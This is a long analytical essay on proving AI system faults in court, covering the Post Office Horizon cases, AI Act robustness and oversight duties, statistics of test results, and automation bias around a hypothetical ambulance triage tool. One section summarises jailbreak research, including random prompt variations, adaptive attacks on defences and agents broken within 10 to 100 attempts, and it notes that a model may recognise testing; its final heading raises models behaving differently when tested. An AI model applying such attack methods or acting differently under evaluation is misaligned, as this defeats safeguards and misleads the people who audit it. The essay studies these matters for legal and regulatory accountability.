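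A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold for doing so is low in principle, and the party relying on the computer must then prove that its evidence is reliable. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove this to the criminal standard. But a defendant first needs some evidence of a fault, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that this is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Sub-postmasters could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and the Post Office's supplier, Fujitsu, held the error log. The Post Office therefore benefited from the lack of evidence, even though Fujitsu had records that could have provided it.

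In October 2012, for example, the Post Office's management data showed that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the money but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. Fujitsu's full audit record, which included the keys pressed in the branch, showed he was right. Fraser held that the Post Office should consult this record in any serious dispute, and certainly before a prosecution. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for some requests, but Fraser did not accept this as an excuse.

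The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence, which closed that April. According to the Expert Witness Institute's summary, EWI (2025), ministers wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. This distinction could be hard to apply to the emergency call, because the audio is a recording, but speech recognition software generated the transcript and may have left out the missing words. Academics from the Probable Futures project urged the government to keep monitoring any reform after it takes effect, because the presumption had stayed in place for years and led to miscarriages of justice. They also wanted the government to budget for costs such as training judges.

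In February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, wanted Parliament to act at once. She proposed bringing back section 69 (amendment published by the UK Parliament). She later redrafted her proposal to abolish the presumption and require court rules that give people a reasonable chance to challenge computer evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Keen, a Conservative, agreed that the presumption had to end.

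The government preferred a narrower change. In the debate on 10 March 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and one complained that this would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". That wording suggests that courts would apply the current law more strictly and the presumption would remain.

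### What an AI developer's records would supply

Horizon had a fixed purpose, and its results could be checked by comparing a branch's cash with its accounts. When the two differed, the audit record could often show why. The triage tool's results can be checked nearly as well, because hospital records usually show later how urgent a call was, though doctors may disagree about borderline cases. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, so a court would first have to decide which tasks it should perform robustly.

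Fault logs would be less useful than they were for Horizon. An AI developer may record crashes and complaints much as Fujitsu did, but a wrong ranking looks like a right one, so it may go unreported until a patient is harmed. Even then, engineers can seldom trace the error to a specific defect, because a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values. Experts would have to rely more on error rates, which they could measure by, for example, rerunning the tool on hundreds of calls with bad lines. The Horizon judgment does not rule this out. Worden's statistics failed because of their assumptions and because they addressed a different question. A direct count of errors under the disputed conditions could avoid both problems.

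Coyne also had almost two decades of service records to search. A supplier that updates its tool every month might have only a few weeks of records for the version that ranked the fatal call, and a later version's good results would not show that the earlier one was robust. A short history matters less if the supplier has kept the exact version and its settings, because a saved AI model can process thousands of old calls in a day. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, but six months would be too short for many lawsuits.

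The records also have to reach the court in time. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 more entries from its error log in September 2019, after the trial had ended, and the judge did not take them into account. Some of its records also had too little detail to help. Until July 2015, its logs of staff with powerful access to Horizon showed at most when they had logged on and off, not what they had changed. With AI, another company may hold the important records, because the triage supplier may have built its tool on that company's model. The hospital should ask for access to those records, and for a log of every change to the model, before it signs the contract.

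## What counts as adequate robustness testing of an AI system?

In the Horizon case, the judge defined robustness without saying how much of it a system needs. Article 15 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it also does not say what makes a level appropriate.

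Another paragraph of Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their operating environment. A bad phone line is such a fault, so the paragraph covers the emergency call. "As possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate", because a supplier can nearly always make a tool slightly more resilient by spending more, and the Act sets no point at which it may stop. A judge would probably read the two phrases together and ask what the supplier could realistically have done, given the risk.

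Article 15 only requires the Commission to "encourage" others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Suppliers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, the level of robustness they tested for. A court can hold a supplier to the robustness level it stated, but the supplier chose that level itself.

Article 9, on risk management, is more specific. Suppliers must test before sale, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose (European Commission's *Article 9*). A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of urgent calls that the tool ranks too low, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on it, such as 1%. A judge can easily check whether the supplier wrote down a limit before the tests. A supplier that saw a failure rate of 8% and then set the limit at 10% broke the rule.

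The article does not specify how strict the limit must be or how many trials are enough. It also does not specify whether a 1% limit applies to the failure rate in the test calls or to the true failure rate in use, which the test can only estimate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who decides this. In practice the supplier decides first, and a regulator or court may disagree later.

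Article 9 also covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through information to users. The supplier might argue that it does not run the phone network. The hospital could reply that the supplier should have designed the tool to warn the nurse that half the transcript was missing.

### Robust in what respect, and against what?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a general definition of robustness is too abstract to test. It cites an international technical report that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. A tester first has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on where and how people will use the system. An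 earlier theory by Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote also includes an explicit tolerance for how much performance may decline.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two image-recognition systems, one that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples and one that detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The kidney system's testers used six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The X-ray system's developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images to see whether it worked on a different population. Both groups measured how well their system separated positive from negative cases, with and without the attacks or the change of population. The systems used the same general type of neural network, but an expert who ran the kidney tests on the X-ray system would have learned little about how it would perform in an American hospital.

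The same four questions apply to the emergency call tool. Suppose two testers run it on the same 1,000 calls made over bad lines, including 50 about life-threatening emergencies. The tool ranks 960 correctly. Of the 40 it ranks wrongly, 10 are life-threatening calls that it ranks too low.

| | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of what? | Share of all calls ranked correctly | Share of life-threatening calls ranked too low |
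| Robustness to what? | Bad phone lines | Bad phone lines |
| In which setting? | The tool alone, without a nurse | The tool alone, without a nurse |
| Within what tolerance? | At most 2 percentage points worse than on clear lines | At most 1% |
| Result | 96%, compared with 97% on clear lines | 10 out of 50, or 20% |
| Verdict | Robust | Not robust |

Neither tester has made a mistake, and they agree on how the tool ranked every call. Their verdicts could also differ if one of them used recordings with background noise rather than missing words, or left out errors a nurse would have caught.

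The second tester's metric is a better fit because the tool's main purpose is to find the people who need an ambulance at once. A judge could reach that conclusion from the contract and the instructions for use. The 1% tolerance is harder to justify, since the second tester could equally have chosen 0.5% or 3%.

### What the draft standards add

A harmonised standard could answer some of these questions, but work on the robustness standard has barely begun. The standards bodies first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together, in a project that started in May 2025. DIN now lists a separate part on robustness, and work on it began on 4 August 2026, two days after the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

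The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but the standards bodies missed its August 2025 deadline. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), had already warned that a standard might be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. The JRC wanted standards to set criteria for choosing robustness measures and to describe the conditions under which suppliers should test. Such a standard would help a judge review how the supplier chose its tests, but would probably not supply the 1%.

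Tamponi and colleagues think general standards will leave suppliers too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose adding standards for particular fields, each with a catalogue of relevant disturbances. A catalogue for emergency calls might include poor lines, strong accents and panicking callers, and a supplier that didn't test for one of these would have to explain why. They also propose a repository of recommended methods that suppliers could contribute to. The repository would keep the advice current, but it could cause new disputes in court. The parties would have to establish which methods it listed on the day of sale, and some suppliers might propose methods that suit their own products.

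CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft standard on cybersecurity, is further along. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. It also says that suppliers cannot eliminate every risk, so a successful attack would not by itself show that a supplier had failed to follow the standard. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the supplier may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A court might then have to decide whether the justification was good enough. The draft's section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for numerical limits that would suit many kinds of system.

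Experts may also rely on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft addition to the ISO/IEC 24029 series that covers statistical methods. The draft could support how an expert estimates a failure rate, but someone would probably still have to decide which rate is acceptable.

### What a test result can prove

Even if the parties agree on a limit, they may disagree about whether the tests show that the tool meets it.

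Suppose the supplier tests the tool on 300 urgent calls with bad lines and it ranks them all correctly. Statisticians would then say, with 95% confidence, that its true failure rate on such calls is no more than about 1%, because a tool with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 independent calls without a failure. To support a limit of 0.1% in the same way, the supplier would need about 3,000 calls without a failure. A service that receives 2,000 such calls a year could expect about 20 to be wrongly ranked at a failure rate of 1%, and about two at 0.1%.

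The calls also have to be independent. A supplier could make 3,000 recordings by adding 100 kinds of artificial noise to each of 30 real calls, but these would provide much less evidence than 3,000 different calls. A tool that handles a call correctly with one kind of noise will often handle the same call correctly with another.

For deliberate attacks, the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Suppose an attack on an AI system works 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten attempts, that chance is about 18%. If a contract says that attackers must have less than a 20% chance of getting through, the system passes a test with ten attempts but fails one with 100.

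A judge would need to know how many attempts a real attacker could make. Someone who phones an ambulance service to jump the queue may get one or two, while someone attacking a public chatbot can automate thousands. Repeated attempts also may not be independent. If the same wording always fails, an attacker gains nothing by sending it 100 times and has to vary it.

Results close to the limit are the hardest to judge. Suppose the contract allows the tool to fail on 0.1% of calls, and an expert finds two failures in 1,000 independent trials. The observed rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, but a tool that meets the limit could easily fail twice by chance.

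The supplier's statistician runs a significance test. She assumes that the true rate is exactly 0.1% and calculates the probability of two or more failures in 1,000 trials. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.26. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so she says the test does not show a breach.

The hospital's statistician asks how likely it is that the true failure rate exceeds 0.1%, given the two failures. He needs a prior, an assumption about how plausible each failure rate was before the test. He chooses a flat prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, and calculates a probability of about 92%.

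Both calculations are correct. A court that asks only what is more likely than not needs to answer the hospital's question, because the p-value is not the probability that the supplier complied. A judge who required a p-value below 0.05 could reject a claim that was more likely than not to be true. A non-significant result does not prove compliance either, especially after a small test.

But the 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Only a thousandth of the range from 0% to 100% lies below the limit, so the flat prior implied a 99.9% chance of breach before anyone ran a test. The test result actually made a breach look less likely. Other starting assumptions give very different answers:

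| Starting assumption | Chance of breach before the 1,000 trials | Chance of breach after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible | 99.9% | 92% |
| The same, but the tool has already passed 2,000 similar trials without a failure | 14% | 42% |
| Breach and compliance are equally likely, and the rate is at most 1% | 50% | 56% |
| Breach and compliance are equally likely, and the rate is at most 2% | 50% | 38% |

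The calculations for even odds treat all failure rates on the same side of the limit as equally likely. Raising the highest plausible rate from 1% to 2% brings the chance of breach below 50%, even though the change allows for a worse tool. A tool that failed 2% of the time would have produced about 20 failures in the test, so a result of two is strong evidence against such high rates. Giving them a share of the initial probability of breach leaves less for the rates that fit the result.

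The judge should therefore ask the hospital's expert why he chose his prior and how his conclusion would change under other reasonable priors. Earlier tests of the same version under similar conditions are a good reason to prefer one prior to another. If the experts cannot justify a prior that decides the question, the evidence may be too evenly balanced to favor either side, and the hospital would then lose because it has the burden of proof.

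If the supplier has kept the exact version, running more trials would usually be better. Suppose the tool fails 40 of 20,000 further trials, when a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 20 failures. The probability of 40 or more failures at that rate is less than one in 10,000, so the evidence for a breach would be clear under every starting assumption in the table. The parties could also avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance on the number of trials and how many failures are allowed.

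### How much safety test results vary

The calculations take the number of failures as given, but in safety tests of large language models, that number can depend heavily on how the testers work.

Testers often use another AI model to grade the answers, because people cannot read them all. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested several commonly used graders and found that, on the same dataset, changing the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered the answers to cause grading errors, some graders classified every harmful answer as safe. A low failure rate in a test report may therefore reflect a poor grader, and the other side should ask how often people checked its decisions.

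The effort that testers put into attacks can make an even larger difference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against attacks on language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and put more effort into improving them, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks that the developers tried, but they were poor evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who had studied them.

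Small changes to a prompt can also get past a system's safeguards if an attacker can try enough of them. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeated harmful requests with random, superficial changes to the text. Within 10,000 attempts per request, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. The success rate rose steadily with more attempts. Some requests were much harder than others, so a single average success rate would not have predicted the results well. If every attempt had had the same 2% chance of success, for example, nearly all requests would have succeeded within a few hundred attempts.

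A public competition produced similar results for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, which is only about one in 30, but when the researchers turned successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

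Results can also change quickly between model versions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later model's. A court that relied on tests of the wrong model could badly overestimate or underestimate the robustness of the one in dispute.

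Companies have since replaced most of the models used in these studies, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The studies also concern safeguards against misuse, which are harder to grade than the ranking of an emergency call. But they give a judge good reason to distrust a percentage reported without details of the test. A useful test report would state the model version and settings, the prompts, the number of attempts and the grader's own error rate. Even a complete report may mislead if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

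### Inadequate without a threshold

In many cases, a judge can find that testing was inadequate without deciding what failure rate would have been acceptable. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, distinguishes whether the supplier completed and recorded tests under difficult conditions, which is a yes or no question, from whether the tests were thorough and covered all relevant scenarios, which depends on context. Some facts can make the answer to the second question almost as clear as the answer to the first.

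One argument is that the supplier's tests left out a condition that the supplier should have foreseen. Article 9 requires suppliers to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and to consider the context in which people will probably use the system. People call ambulances from moving cars and stairwells, so some calls to an emergency call tool will come over bad lines. If none of the 40,000 test calls did, the supplier did not know how often its tool failed on such calls, and no choice of threshold would fix that. The hospital could strengthen its case with its own call statistics or complaints from the supplier's other customers.

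The supplier has a stronger case if its tests did include some bad lines. It might show that calls on bad lines made up the same share of test calls as of real calls. But if bad lines are rare, even a representative sample may include too few of these calls to reveal a serious problem, so the judge would still have to consider whether there were enough.

The supplier may also have ignored its own results. Suppose it set a maximum failure rate of 5% in advance, then found that the tool gave too low a rank to 25 of 300 urgent calls with bad lines, or just over 8%. If the supplier sold the tool anyway, the judge can apply the supplier's own limit instead of choosing one. There might be an innocent explanation, such as doctors having labelled some of the calls wrongly. But the supplier should then have a record of who found the mistakes, when, and whether they also checked the calls that the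 tool had apparently ranked correctly.

The supplier may also have tested a different version of the tool from the one it sold. If it tested one version in March and sold another in June with new speech recognition software, the March results are weak evidence of how the June version handles bad lines. An update that only changed the colour of a button would matter much less. The supplier can avoid this problem by rerunning the tests after each significant update. Under the draft risk management standard in the iTeh Standards catalogue, the test plan is a written document in the supplier's risk management file. A judge could compare the plan with the test report and the update log to see which version the supplier tested and whether it carried out the planned tests.

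A less obvious problem is testing a system on the same calls it was trained on, because it may do well on those and badly on new ones. The AI Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, and a test on training calls is not independent. An expert could look for overlap by comparing the training and test recordings, if the supplier has kept both.

These facts show that the supplier tested badly, but not that the tool was insufficiently robust. If the hospital's contract requires adequate testing, the bad testing may be enough to prove a breach, although the hospital's compensation could still depend on what better tests would have revealed. A regulator could rely on the testing duties in Article 9 without proving a breach of Article 15. The dead man's family would have to connect the poor testing to his death, for example by showing that tests with bad lines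 would have exposed the fault and led the supplier to correct it.

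## When is human oversight meaningful?

A triage tool that performs badly on poor phone lines might still be safe enough if nurses catch its mistakes. The nurse who took the fatal call had only about fifteen seconds and accepted the tool's ranking, so the hospital and the supplier may well disagree about whether this counts as oversight.

The contract uses the word "meaningful", while the AI Act uses "effectively". Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (the official online text as amended to July 2026), oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with" the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

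### The five abilities in Article 14

The supplier must provide the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.** The nurse would need to know that the tool does worse on bad lines, and to see that half the words are missing.
- **Remain aware of automation bias**, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
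- **Interpret the output correctly.** A nurse who sees a 4 should be able to tell whether the tool had clear evidence of a minor problem or almost no evidence of anything.
- **Disregard or override the output** in any particular situation.
- **Intervene or stop the system**, so that it halts "in a safe state". If the hospital has too few nurses to handle calls without the tool, stopping it could endanger more callers than leaving it on.

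An expert can check most of these by looking at the screen, the instructions and the controls. Awareness of automation bias is harder to check, because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss how difficult this requirement will be to enforce. A supplier could show the nurses a warning every morning and say that it had enabled awareness, but they might agree with the warning and still accept nearly every ranking.

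Article 14 is mainly about what the supplier makes possible. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the hospital's duties as deployer. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the tool. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when nurses follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.

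Neither article mentions time. A judge could treat enough time as part of the "necessary support", but the hospital would point out that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. The answer may depend on the instructions. If they require at least 40 seconds per call and the hospital allows 15, the hospital has not followed them, and the judge does not need to interpret "support". Suppliers therefore have a good reason to put numbers in their instructions, but they also have a reason to ask for too much. An instruction to read every transcript in full would formally protect the supplier, even if it knew that no emergency service could comply.

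A harmonised standard could set limits on such instructions. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, belongs to a series whose other parts cover logging and transparency, according to a Portail Qualité data sheet. A court could use logs to see how long the nurse had the call open and whether they looked at the transcript. The data sheet also lists ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight, as still under development in July 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, which a judge could consult but would not have to follow.

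### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

These duties do not apply yet, but judges have ruled on a similar question under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if a human made a real contribution to the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to include a human in the process, and courts have had to decide whether that human's contribution was real.

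The best-known case concerns four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, Uber argued that software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted a similar explanation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and that the court considered this human intervention meaningful.

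On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation that the barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes. Several facts counted against Uber:

- The reviewers worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to put their side, as the trade news site TaxiPoint reports.
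- Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.
- Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions.
- The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first block and whose fate it had then decided on the basis of a conversation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

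The two courts seem to have disagreed mainly about evidence. The District Court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted signs that the procedure had made a difference in these cases. The Court of Appeal's approach suits a dispute about oversight better, because almost any company can write a protocol requiring its staff to think carefully. An interview is also imperfect evidence, since a reviewer can hold one after making up their mind.

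Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Generally, at least two competent people must verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. A court can easily check whether two people confirmed the match. But Uber's procedure also required two people, so a court would still need to check whether they had examined the match or merely clicked "confirm".

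In a parallel ruling the same day, the court considered Ola, another ride-hailing company. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes at the two companies that the court treated as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and producing "fraud probability scores". So decisions made long before anyone loses their account can count as automated.

The finding also determines whether a person can demand an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court applied one GDPR right to information only to fully automated decisions. It ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind such decisions and roughly how much weight each had. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person formally decides. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data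 protection authority, which granted a request in such a case.

### When the human follows the score

Human oversight may also mean little if the human decision nearly always follows a computer's score. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

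The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender could not explain a score the agency had calculated, and the agency would not have had to explain the lender's decision. The ruling focuses on what the person at the end of the process usually does, rather than what they are allowed to do.

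Under this reasoning, a caller could argue that the tool makes the decision if the hospital's nurses almost always accept its ranking. The GDPR already applies, and its exceptions are particularly narrow for health data. But SCHUFA calculated the scores itself and sent them to banks, whereas the hospital may run the triage tool on its own computers. In that case the hospital, not the supplier, would probably have made the automated decision.

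Later cases have mostly concerned decisions in which no human took part. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If the credit agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. A similar procedure would help in a dispute over oversight if the supplier did not want to reveal how the tool ranks calls.

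In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), and it has appealed. The courts may therefore have to decide whether a suspension still counts as automated if the driver can get a human review afterwards.

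Article 22 of the GDPR sets a lower standard for human involvement than Article 14 of the AI Act. A reviewer who listens to a driver for an hour has clearly taken part in the decision, even if they are poor at recognising fraud. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, so a court would also have to consider whether the reviewer's involvement reduces the risk.

### Inside the control room

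The GDPR cases still suggest what evidence a judge should ask for. European data protection guidelines, which Metikoš summarises, require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The nurses formally have that authority, but the hospital might make them write a justification each time they raise a ranking and none when they accept one. When calls are waiting, the extra work discourages nurses from disagreeing. If managers also criticise nurses who send "too many" ambulances, the nurses have little authority in practice.

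The nurses also need information that does not come from the tool. If they see only the ranking and the transcript, they are likely to repeat the speech recognition software's errors. A nurse who can play back the audio may hear that a caller is struggling to breathe. Similarly, Uber's reviewers could have learned something new by talking to the drivers.

A court can ask what the nurse was supposed to check and whether anyone could have done so in the time available. It does not have to set a universal minimum. Suppose a typical transcript has 400 words and a nurse reads four words a second. Reading it all takes 100 seconds. The nurse can read about 60 words in 15 seconds and about 160 in 40 seconds. Even the 40-second limit is too short for a full check, though it may be enough to notice gaps and listen to part of the recording.

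Training records are easy to produce, but they show only that the nurses attended a course. It would be more useful to know whether the course included calls that the tool had ranked wrongly, and how many of those errors the nurses noticed.

The most tempting evidence is the override rate, or how often nurses change the ranking. Suppose nurses with 40 seconds per call override 1% of rankings. A lawyer for the family would call this rubber-stamping, and the supplier would answer that the tool is seldom wrong. Both explanations fit the figure, as two invented hospitals show:

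| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calls the tool ranked wrongly | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong rankings that nurses corrected | 90 | 40 |
| Correct rankings that nurses changed | 10 | 60 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong rankings after the nurses' review | 20 | 820 |

At Hospital A, nurses catch 90% of the tool's errors. At Hospital B, they catch 5% and introduce more errors than they remove, so callers would have been slightly better off without review. A high override rate can be just as misleading, because nurses who distrust the tool may change many correct rankings.

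The judge therefore needs to know which rankings were wrong. Hospital records can often show this later. An expert could also replay old calls to the nurses, including some that the tool had ranked wrongly, and count how many errors they caught under the usual time limit. Poor results would be more informative than good ones, because nurses may be more alert in a test than at four in the morning, and may find errors more easily if the test contains many more than a normal shift.

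### Do overseers catch the errors?

Experiments suggest that qualified people often miss errors by an AI system, even when they could have made the right decision alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

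Warnings and training may not solve this problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group's average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

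These doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, more than twelve minutes each. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from a patient. Still, its results make it harder to argue that nurses with a short course and 40 seconds will reliably catch the triage tool's mistakes.

Overseers can also fail to correct unfair recommendations. The JRC reported a 2025 experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights, but a reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice a pattern of discrimination across thousands.

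In the mammography experiment, many experienced radiologists did reject wrong suggestions, and other screens, incentives or working methods might have helped more of them do so. These experiments don't show that oversight always fails, but they give a court good reason not to assume that a qualified person with an override button makes a system safe.

### Does the clause ask for the impossible?

Some critics think the EU AI Act relies on oversight that people cannot provide. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there is no evidence that such oversight works. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one speaker warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

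The objection becomes stronger as systems become faster and more capable. A person cannot read 20,000 lines of code as quickly as an AI system can write them. If the system is also the better programmer, the reviewer may reject good code and approve code with subtle faults. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the humans were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. On this evidence, adding a human decision-maker may do the most harm where the system is most capable.

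An overseer does not always have to be better than the system at its main task. A nurse who ranks calls less accurately on average than an AI tool can still notice that a transcript is half empty. A programmer can run tests on code they could not have written. And someone can stop a system that is behaving strangely even if they don't know the cause.

A court could also judge the whole arrangement by its measured effect. This fits Article 14, under which oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risk. The judge would compare the errors that remain after the nurses' review with those the tool makes alone, and Hospital B would fail. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that checklists are cheap but may miss oversight that does not work, while proper experiments are expensive and depend on the setting. It is also unclear which system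 updates would require a new experiment. For rare disasters, there may never be enough cases to measure the effect directly. A court would then have to rely on simulations and on the kinds of evidence that counted in the Uber case.

Another reply is to give the supplier more of the duty, because it can change the tool more easily than a hospital can change human attention. The supplier could make the tool refuse to rank a call when too many words are missing, or give such calls a high priority until a nurse has listened to them. Article 14 already requires suppliers to identify oversight measures before sale, and they can build these into the system where technically feasible. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that harmonised standards should refer to research on automation bias and hold both suppliers and deployers accountable. That seems right for the triage tool, because the supplier designed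 the screen and the hospital chose the fifteen seconds. How much each must pay for the man's death is a separate question of liability.

Measuring the effect is the more promising approach for a court, but careful trials might show that the tool alone makes fewer dangerous errors than it does with any practical form of human review. Article 14 would still require a system that "natural persons" can effectively oversee, so the supplier could not just remove the nurses. It might give them other work, such as checking samples of calls, watching for unusual patterns and stopping the tool if its error rate rises. A judge could reasonably accept this as oversight, since the Act does not generally require a person to approve every output. If this also had no useful effect, the natural reading of Article 14 is that the supplier may not sell the system for this purpose, however well it performs.

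## What if a system behaves differently when it is tested?

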